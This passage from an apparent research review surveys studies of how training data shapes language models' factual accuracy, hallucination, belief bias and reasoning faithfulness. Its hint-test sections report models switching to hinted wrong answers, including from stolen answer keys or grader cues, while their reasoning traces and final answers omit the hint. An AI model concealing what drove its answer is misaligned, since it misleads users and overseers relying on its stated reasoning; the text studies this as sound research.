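In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus an offset, which was looked up in a table of ten using the last digit of one number in the problem. A model could learn this rule. Krestnikov compared these errors with random ones, scoring both against the same set of about 17.5 possible wrong answers per problem.

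In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with the learnable rule, against a baseline of about 50%. The contrast remained in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When Krestnikov made the offset depend on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share stayed close to 50%.

The correct answer's share can fall below 50% without the model having adopted the false rule. In a comparison with only the wrong answer that the rule selects, the correct answer still had a share of 65.1%. Together, the two figures imply that roughly a third of the probability went to other wrong answers. The rule may have drawn the model towards the false system or only made it less confident about multiplication. The saved results are not enough to tell which.

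Krestnikov originally proposed that training favours text the model can compress. On this account, a false system should lose more probability if it takes more information to describe. Two experiments failed to support this:

- Several false rules: Krestnikov replaced one false rule with a random choice among several. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's pairwise wins from 47.0% to 79.1%, but its share went from 47.9% to 47.8%.
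- A longer false rule: Krestnikov gave a single rule more offsets to store. At 86 million parameters, going from one offset to 64 raised the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%. Against all possible errors, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

In both experiments, the apparent gain arose because the model failed to predict which error would appear. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows as the description of the false system gets longer.

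The one-offset rule in the second experiment is also an exception to the main finding, and it shows that consistent errors don't always escape filtering. The rule is perfectly coherent because it adds the same number to the first product in every problem, yet the correct solution still scored above 50% at every model size. Unlike the other coherent rules, it leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference in results.

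For accuracy, these results mostly support the data view, but the proportion of false statements in a data set is a poor measure of their effect, because a thousand errors that follow one rule can reduce accuracy more than a thousand unrelated ones. The evidence comes from fairly small models and mostly from artificial mathematics, where nothing identifies the source of a solution.

### Telling truthful sources from untruthful ones

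In ordinary text, a model may be able to judge whether a statement is likely to be true by its source. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that sources that tend to be truthful share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a truthful persona and infer from a prompt whether such a source probably wrote it. This would let the model learn something more general than which individual claims are common.

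They first tested Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA. Before the model wrote anything, a probe on its activations predicted whether its answer would be true. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of true answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automated judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the share that human judges rated true to 6.7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement.

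A simpler explanation for some of the gain is that the model learned to open with "No", as the true answers often do. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their test on a separate set of misconceptions is relevant to it. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score on that set only from 54.2% to 59.4%, with margins of error of about ten points. Untruthful fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 30.7%. The evidence that truthful fine-tuning makes models more truthful on other subjects is therefore weaker than the first result suggests.

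Their arithmetic experiment tests more directly whether pretraining data can produce a truthful persona. Each equation begins with a symbol for its source, and each operator has one true and one false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might truly mean addition, giving 5, while some sources treat it as subtraction and write 1. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two kinds of data:

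1. With a truthful persona, two sources were usually right about all four operators, and a third was usually wrong about all of them.
2. Without one, each of the three sources was right about only two operators, with little overlap between them.

Both data sets also included four sources whose equations used only three of the operators, to test how the model would complete their equations with the fourth. With a truthful persona in the data, the model gave true answers for a source that had been right about the other three operators and false answers for one that had been wrong about them. Without a persona, the model didn't show this pattern. It even gave false answers for the most truthful of the four, because the most similar other source in its training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

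Probes also recovered both the true and the false answer from the model's activations just before it answered, whichever source it was imitating. The model seems to compute both answers and then select one. If larger models do the same, fine-tuning could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them new facts. But real text rarely labels its sources so clearly, and truthful people sometimes disagree.

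### How a representation of truth could arise

Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones in a model's activations, as the first section described. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require labels or differences in style. It assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page has just called the moon landing a hoax, a model can better predict the next claim by detecting that the page is unreliable.

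Their evidence that this happens in real text comes from 2,913 news articles. About 2.1% of the event mentions are labeled "certain-false", and two mentions in the same article both have this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect support, because the label means that an event did not happen, which an article can report truthfully.

To study the mechanism, they trained small models on sequences of the form *x*, *y*, *x*′, *y*′, where *x* and *x*′ are subjects and *y* and *y*′ their attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability *q*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the correct attributes can check *y* to find out which kind of sequence it is reading, and then predict *y*′ with more or less confidence. When the number of attributes is very large, this reduces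 the average loss on *y*′ by

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*).

The saving is 1 bit per sequence at *q* = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at *q* = 0.99, and zero at *q* = 1, because every sequence is then true.

The models learned in two phases. At *q* = 0.99, they memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear classifier could not separate true sequences from false ones until after about 7,500. In the simplest version of the model, the network retrieves the attribute it has stored for *x* and compares it with the *y* in the text. If they match, the two signals partly cancel, leaving a shorter activation vector. A normalization step then scales all vectors to the same length, which makes the model more confident about *y*′ after a true statement.

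In the fully trained models, the encoding still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were. Removing every falsehood from pretraining text could therefore keep a model from learning to distinguish true statements from false ones, since the distinction may not help it predict text that is all true.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct completion about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct completion more probable again. This suggests the encoding affects the model's answers, though a larger model may compute it differently.

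In this work, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. If a corpus mostly said that Churchill was French, the same mechanism would treat "British" as false. Such a representation could help a model discount scattered errors and unreliable sources, but not a falsehood that the text repeats consistently.

### Errors from error-free text

Removing false statements from the training data would not remove all false answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained on perfectly accurate text can still be expected to make errors about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule connects to other facts, such as a person's birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions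 and can reply "I don't know".

In their model of the problem, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers. The training text contains only correct answers and "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *d*.

The terms are:

- err: the probability that the model answers wrongly, for questions from the same distribution as in training.
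- *N*: the number of training examples, each a question with a response.
- sr: the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by *N*.
- *E*: the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays if leap days are ignored.
- *d*: the model's miscalibration. Call *A* the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*. Then *d* is the difference between how often the model writes responses in *A* and how often they occur in the distribution that the training text comes from.

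Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements: four about Einstein, four about Marie Curie, and one each about two obscure people. The singleton rate, the share of statements about someone who appears only once, is 2/10, or 20%. Alan Turing showed that this rate estimates the chance that the next example will be new, so about one in five future questions should be about a person the corpus has never mentioned. The known birthdays don't help answer those questions, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

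Ten examples are too few for the formal guarantee because they make the third term very large. In the table, the number of examples increases while the singleton rate stays at 20% and the model stays perfectly calibrated (*d* = 0).

| Training examples | Third term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | no guarantee |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

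The guarantee is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learning method that would have an error rate of at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples.

A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" to every unfamiliar name. But the people who wrote the training text usually knew the birthdays they wrote about, so the model would use the phrase much more often than it appears in the text. This increases *d* and weakens the guarantee by about as much as it reduces the errors.

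Pretraining works against such a change. Imagine multiplying the probability of every response in *A* by a number *s*, then rescaling so that all probabilities again add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the loss changes at the rate

*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*),

where *p̂*(*A*) is how often the model writes responses in *A* and *p*(*A*) is how often they occur in the training distribution. If the two differ, a small change in *s* lowers the loss, so training tends to bring them together and keep *d* small. The pretraining objective therefore favours a plausible date over an admission of ignorance even when every statement in the corpus is true.

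Kalai and colleagues prove their result by showing that a model which writes only valid statements could also be used to recognise them. Consider a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Ignoring questions and "I don't know" for simplicity, they show that

err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − *V*/*E* − *d*,

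where *V* is the number of valid statements and *E* is now the total number of possible errors. For birthdays that never appear in training, no classifier can do much better than a coin toss, and a misclassification rate near 50% implies an error rate near 100%.

The argument covers fewer errors than the paper's title might suggest. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known papers, or about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger. Those errors need another explanation, such as limited capability. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that one version of the original bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large relative to the number of unseen statements, without a further assumption about how probable those statements are. Finally, the argument applies only to calibrated models.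 A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no such errors. Post-training can move a model toward that behavior, although scoring rules that reward guessing push it back.

This refutes the simple version of the data view, in which truthful text produces truthful answers. Data composition still matters, because the singleton rate is a property of the data. Repeating a rare fact could improve accuracy more than deleting a false statement. The training objective also matters, because it determines what the model does when the text doesn't contain the answer.

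These errors also differ from the mistaken belief about Rome's latitude in the first section because they can change between attempts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model with a stable false belief would have given the same date each time. If a reasoning trace relies on a guess, every later step may still be valid, but a second attempt may start from a different false premise.

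### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training on true statements can even make a model less accurate about things it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each factual question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts. All the answers in these sets came from the same reference database, and the test questions were about other facts.

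The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it eventually learned them, its test accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the relationship as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where accuracy is in percent, *k* is the fraction of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and *u* is the same fraction for unknown facts. With an evenly divided set, a model that has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has fitted the unknown ones as well, the prediction is 36.4%.

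The damage was much greater for the facts the model had known best. It answered 55.8% of questions about these facts correctly after long training on unknown facts alone, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts. When training on unknown facts stopped early, the model still answered 95.6% correctly, because it had not yet learned most of the new facts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that most of the damage that examples with unknown facts do to existing knowledge is not explained by the common view that they teach a model to answer whether or not it knows. They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones. It remained stable when the training set contained no unknown facts.

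They then taught the model invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with codes it fell by no more than four. If the examples had mainly taught the model to guess, or if it had run out of room for facts, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

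Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between similar names. In their simplified account, each name has an internal vector, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the model's score for "Milan is in Greece" in proportion to the inner product of the two names' vectors. In support of this account, partly scrambled names caused intermediate losses, which increased with the names' similarity to real city names.

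Their experiments measure only how well a model retains what it already knew, so fine-tuning might still teach it to guess about things it never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. It also cites a finding that newly learned answers became more probable in unrelated contexts.

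Kaplan and colleagues removed most of the interference by changing the training process while keeping the same facts. They briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and then continued training the model on both known and new facts while penalizing changes from the copy's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler penalty also used in reinforcement learning. The model learned the new facts almost as well as before, and its accuracy on old facts fell by only about two points instead of 15.

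The method also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's instruction-following data set, where most facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning but by only 1.7 with the penalty, which also slightly improved the quality of the model's responses. Both versions learned from the same examples, so the composition of the data can't explain the difference. This is evidence against the strong version of the data view, even for simple factual accuracy.

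## Do models inherit human rationalization and bias from text?

People often argue for conclusions that they reached on other grounds. A model that learns to reason by imitating their written arguments may learn to rationalize too, even if every statement in those arguments is true. Rationalization mainly threatens faithfulness, one of the four properties of truthful reasoning.

### The argument from human text

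The argument has four premises:

1. People often misreport why they judged as they did.
2. They reason largely to justify themselves to others.
3. Published text records finished justifications more often than the search behind them.
4. Language models learn to imitate that text.

It concludes that a model's reasoning trace will tend to justify its answer rather than report what produced it.

Psychologists have good evidence that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their decisions. Barez and colleagues cite a 1977 review of this evidence by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Barez and colleagues also describe studies of split-brain patients, in whom the two halves of the brain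 can't communicate normally. The half that controls speech would explain actions the other half had started, without access to the real cause.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments between people. This would help explain why people are better at finding support for their own views than at testing them.

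The claim about published text is plausible, but it's harder to measure. Someone who wants to win an argument online may think of several points and post a tidy version of the best one. People almost never add that they were afraid of looking foolish. On this view, imitation of human writers is enough to explain why a model leaves out the real cause of its answer. But text also includes diaries, confessions and programmers' notes on failed attempts, so the argument depends on how much each kind influences a model.

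If models rationalize mainly because they imitate human text, base models should already do it, and models with the same pretraining should do it about equally often. Models trained on text without human arguments should not rationalize.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually look for rationalization with the hint test from the first section. Barez and colleagues describe an early version from 2023 by Miles Turpin and colleagues. Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Like the shoppers' explanations, the models' explanations never mentioned the position.

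Turpin and colleagues also tested prompts that suggested a wrong answer. "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a sensible sentence about soccer. When the prompt suggested that it wasn't, the model changed its answer to agree and gave the reason that shooting from outside the eighteen is not a common phrase in soccer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

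*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this to 12 open-weight models, some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace in each case acknowledged relying on the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended strongly on the kind of hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

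| What the prompt says | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

This order partly fits the argument from human text. People rarely write that they agreed with an expert out of deference or repeated themselves to look consistent, but they would probably remark on a stolen answer key. Models might also remark on a stolen key because it is more unusual in a prompt, or because developers trained them to comment on misconduct.

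The absolute rates are much less certain than the differences between hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. The rates also depend on the judge. A second method, which looked for key phrases and then had three other models judge unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for the first. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%. Young checked the methods against each other but not against human labels.

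Words associated with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a keyword search can't show this, and a short answer would leave out most of the trace even without suppression. Still, the gap resembles the one between a person's private reasoning and the version they publish.

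Another comparison suggests that the habit isn't purely inherited. Barez and colleagues report a test by James Chua and Owain Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, so differences in pretraining text can't explain the gap. Pretraining may still have supplied both ways of writing, with post-training making one far more common, but that would fit only the weak version of the data view.

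### What an omission means

A model can leave a hint out of its reasoning trace without concealing anything. One explanation, which could be called nudged reasoning, is that the hint slightly changes many small choices in the trace, such as which fact to bring up or whether to double-check a step, but no single choice depends on the hint enough to make it worth mentioning.

An invented example shows how much small changes can add up. Suppose a model considers 21 points independently in its trace and gives whichever answer most of them support. If each point has a 40% chance of supporting the hinted answer, the model gives that answer about 17% of the time. If the hint raises this chance to 50%, the model gives that answer half the time. Every point might also have appeared without the hint, so a reader would have trouble finding anything wrong with the trace.

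The account also explains why models mention some hints. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the model's working, so the model has to address the conflict in its trace. A helpful hint agrees with the rest, so mentioning it would add nothing to the solution.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether traces that omit a hint still carry its influence. They recorded one trace from the plain question and another from the question with a hint, then combined each prompt with each trace. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, they define

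direct effect = average of *p*(hinted prompt, plain trace) − *p*(plain prompt, plain trace),

indirect effect = average of *p*(plain prompt, hinted trace) − *p*(plain prompt, plain trace).

The direct effect is how much the hint changes the answer when the trace stays the same, and the indirect effect is how much the changed trace affects the answer once the hint is removed. With a professor's suggestion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for Gemma-3-4B. When tags in the prompt gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, which looks more like an answer chosen first and justified afterwards.

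These results show that the trace often matters, but they don't rule out rationalization. Even if the model had chosen the wrong answer before it started writing, a persuasive argument for that answer would make it more likely in a prompt without the hint. Nudging and rationalization differ in when the hint takes effect. As researchers transplant more sentences from the start of a hinted trace, the hinted answer should become steadily more likely under nudging, but its probability could jump early if the model had fixed its answer at the start. Informal experiments on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model have found a mostly gradual rise.

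Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a trace may omit a hint because the trace is incomplete, as any summary is. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this chance approached 90% at *k* = 16. It barely rose with *k* for the answer tags and for a hint that marked the suggested option with black squares.

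The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 89% of the time. A user normally sees only one trace, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. The model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (its precision), and it found only 31% of the real mentions (its recall).

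Whether to call such a trace unfaithful depends partly on how much a faithful explanation can omit. Barez and colleagues allow only minor omissions, and a hint that changes the final answer is hard to call minor, even if it barely affected each sentence. So the nudged-reasoning account is a good argument that the trace isn't dishonest, but a weaker argument that it is faithful.

A hint can influence any model whose next word depends on the whole prompt, whatever its training text says about human motives. This weakens the case for inheritance. Imitation may explain why models don't usually list their influences, but it isn't needed to explain how a hint affects their reasoning.

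### Contradictory answers without a hint

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for rationalization in ordinary questions. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", and removed pairs where both questions could reasonably have the same answer. They then asked 15 models and one base model each question ten times.

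In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was farther south, it correctly reasoned from the hemispheres and answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was farther south, it incorrectly answered No in 126 of 200. One of those traces included the argument that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but the model applied different standards to the two questions to reach the same answer.

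Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards Yes or No by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
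| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The base model's score matters most for the inheritance argument because the model had received no post-training, yet it produced more contradictory pairs than the related post-trained model. Preference rewards therefore can't be necessary for this behaviour, although they may make it more common in other models.

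Some of these contradictions could arise without rationalization, because reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls, and different facts can lead to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely because models often changed the facts in the direction that supported their usual answer, for instance by giving a film a different release date. Probes could also partly predict the lean toward that answer from the model's activations before the reasoning trace began. But the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and don't claim to have settled the direction of causation.

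Even if these are rationalizations, they don't seem to have a human motive. People who argue for a bad answer are often protecting a reputation or a belief, but nobody has an obvious stake in answering No to questions about salt flats. A model may have learned from people how to argue plausibly for a given answer, but favour that answer because of incidental wording.

### Belief bias in logic problems

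Some errors resemble human ones more closely. People tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable and reject a valid one if its conclusion is not. Psychologists call this belief bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give examples of both:

- Invalid but believable: all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers.
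- Valid but unbelievable: all mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk.

Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models make similar errors. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarizes later work that found the same bias in syllogisms, rules of propositional logic and the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

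A reasoning trace doesn't necessarily help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to reason step by step often kept the bias of their direct answers. In one case, a model called an argument a classic example of valid deduction, apparently because its conclusion, that birds aren't cows, is true. This trace fails on validity, as described in the first section, and may also rationalize an answer the model had already reached because the conclusion was plausible.

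Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured the bias as accuracy on problems where logic and plausibility agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict. The bias averaged 10.8 points. It was below two points for the strongest models and reached 46.9 for some of the weaker ones.

The high bias scores are hard to interpret, because half of the problems used nonsense words and counted as unbelievable. The published totals imply that the congruent set had 64 invalid arguments and 18 valid ones, while the incongruent set had 20 invalid and 58 valid. A model that called everything invalid would get 78% of the congruent problems right and 26% of the incongruent ones, giving it a bias of 52 points even if it ignored the content. The low bias scores of the strongest models are more informative, since a model that gets nearly every problem right can't show much bias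 of any kind.

A more recent test avoids the imbalance. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. It scores each system as

accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + *c*)],

where *c* measures how much believability affects the system's judgements. At *c* = 0 there is no penalty, while *c* = 1 divides the accuracy by about 1.7.

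Other human-like errors have also become less common in newer models. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger versions of GPT-3 increasingly fell for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, as people do, but that the ChatGPT models mostly avoided these mistakes. Web text still contains them, so training on it doesn't make them unavoidable. This is compatible with the inheritance argument if the argument claims only that models can learn the errors from text. The same text includes explanations of famous puzzles, and post-training can favour the careful answer.

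A model that shows a human bias didn't necessarily learn it from human errors. If a corpus contained only valid arguments from true premises, every conclusion in it would be true, so plausibility would be an excellent clue to what comes after "therefore". A model trained on this corpus could develop belief bias without ever reading a fallacy. The training data would still be responsible, but removing human errors wouldn't help, though adding valid arguments with absurd conclusions might.

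### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The swap experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, introduced earlier, is the most direct attempt to find out where human-like biases come from. They swapped the fine-tuning sets of OLMo-7B and T5-11B, producing three models for each combination of model and fine-tuning set, and scored all 12 on 32 biases. For 30 of these biases, the test had 1,000 cases, each comparing a neutral prompt with one designed to trigger the bias.

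One case concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The model decides what share of a company's test equipment to assign to a new procedure. The biasing prompt first asks whether it intends to assign more than 74%. If the model chooses 40% without this question and 60% with it, the score is (60 − 40)/60, or about 0.33. A score of zero means no effect, and a negative score means the model moved in the opposite direction from people.

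Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and separate and near 0 when the grouping barely separates the models.

| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
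| By fine-tuning set | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by pretrained model works best, and an algorithm that received no labels produced nearly the same groups. The pretrained model explains more of the variation than the fine-tuning set does, but all the scores are low, so much of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it is due to chance, since three copies of OLMo that differed only in their random seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

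The results for belief bias are especially hard to explain if models simply inherit human bias from text. On valid arguments, OLMo scored about −0.2 after fine-tuning on either set, and T5 scored about 0.1. The direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model, as Itzhak and colleagues predicted, but OLMo's bias was the reverse of the human one. A model can evidently get a stable bias from pretraining without copying it from people.

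The bias also didn't appear before fine-tuning. Both base models had bias scores close to zero on valid arguments. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. The base models may also have been unable to do the task. They scored 28.6% and 23.0% on a four-option general knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%. A model that guesses has no measurable bias, so the near-zero bias scores can't show whether the models had a latent one.

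In this experiment, "pretraining" covers more than data. OLMo learned to predict each token from the ones before it, while T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text. T5 also has a separate component for reading the input. Their biases could therefore differ because of the training objective, as well as the differences in size and architecture noted earlier.

Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Both base models predict the next token and have similar designs, so this makes T5's unusual architecture a less likely explanation. But the pretraining text for both is unpublished, and their training may have differed in other ways.

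The replication also answers the concern that Itzhak and colleagues' lighter fine-tuning might have preserved more of the pretrained model's behaviour. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut one instruction set from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their version of T5 scored 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the original fine-tuned T5. But the six other models had received full fine-tuning and still grouped by pretrained model.

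This is fairly good evidence that something about the pretrained model shapes its later biases, but it doesn't show that human bias in the text is the cause. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining the same architecture on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. The evidence also concerns the choices models make rather than whether their traces report the reasons for those choices.

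### Unfaithful traces without human arguments

A model can also produce an unfaithful trace by imitating honest human explanations, even if the text it learned from contains no rationalization. Barez and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its activations found one process that estimated the size of the sum and others that worked like entries in a lookup table. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

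Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, removed human text altogether. They trained small models from scratch on two million arithmetic problems, each with one intermediate step. A typical line is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers then corrupted some of the data but left the correct final answers in place. They replaced a number in the question with a random one in a fraction ε₁ of the examples, and did the same to the first number of the intermediate step in a fraction ε₂.

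When Wang and colleagues edited the written step of a model trained on clean data, its answer changed, even though computing the answer directly from the question would have fit the training examples equally well. They attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since computing the answer from the written step takes one operation instead of the two needed from the question. When they made the question harder, the models kept using the written step at higher levels of noise.

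Above a certain level of noise, the models stopped relying on the step. At ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the question is wrong in about 1% of examples and the step in about 10%. When the two disagree, the question is usually correct, so a model can reduce its loss by ignoring the step it has just written. It still writes the step because the training text always includes one.

This reasoning is unfaithful because the trace has little effect on the answer, and it arose in data with no people, motives or excuses. At least one kind of unfaithful trace therefore doesn't require human rationalization. The result is less relevant to cases involving hints, where the trace may well determine the answer but omits the hint that shaped it. The models are also tiny and take a single reasoning step, so developers can't use these noise levels to work out how clean a real corpus has to be.

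Data still mattered a great deal in this experiment, but through the reliability of the written steps rather than the honesty of the people who wrote them. Sincere but careless worked solutions could teach a model to ignore its own working. The length of training mattered too. At the noise levels above, with the mix of data unchanged, the same model first relied on the written step, then became uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally ignored the step.

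## Do models learn checking and self-correction from human text?

Human text also contains examples of habits that should make reasoning more truthful, such as a mathematician testing a result on a simple case or a programmer explaining why a first fix failed. If models can learn rationalization from text, they might learn these habits the same way.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied four such behaviors using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The table illustrates each behavior with an invented line of reasoning about this puzzle.

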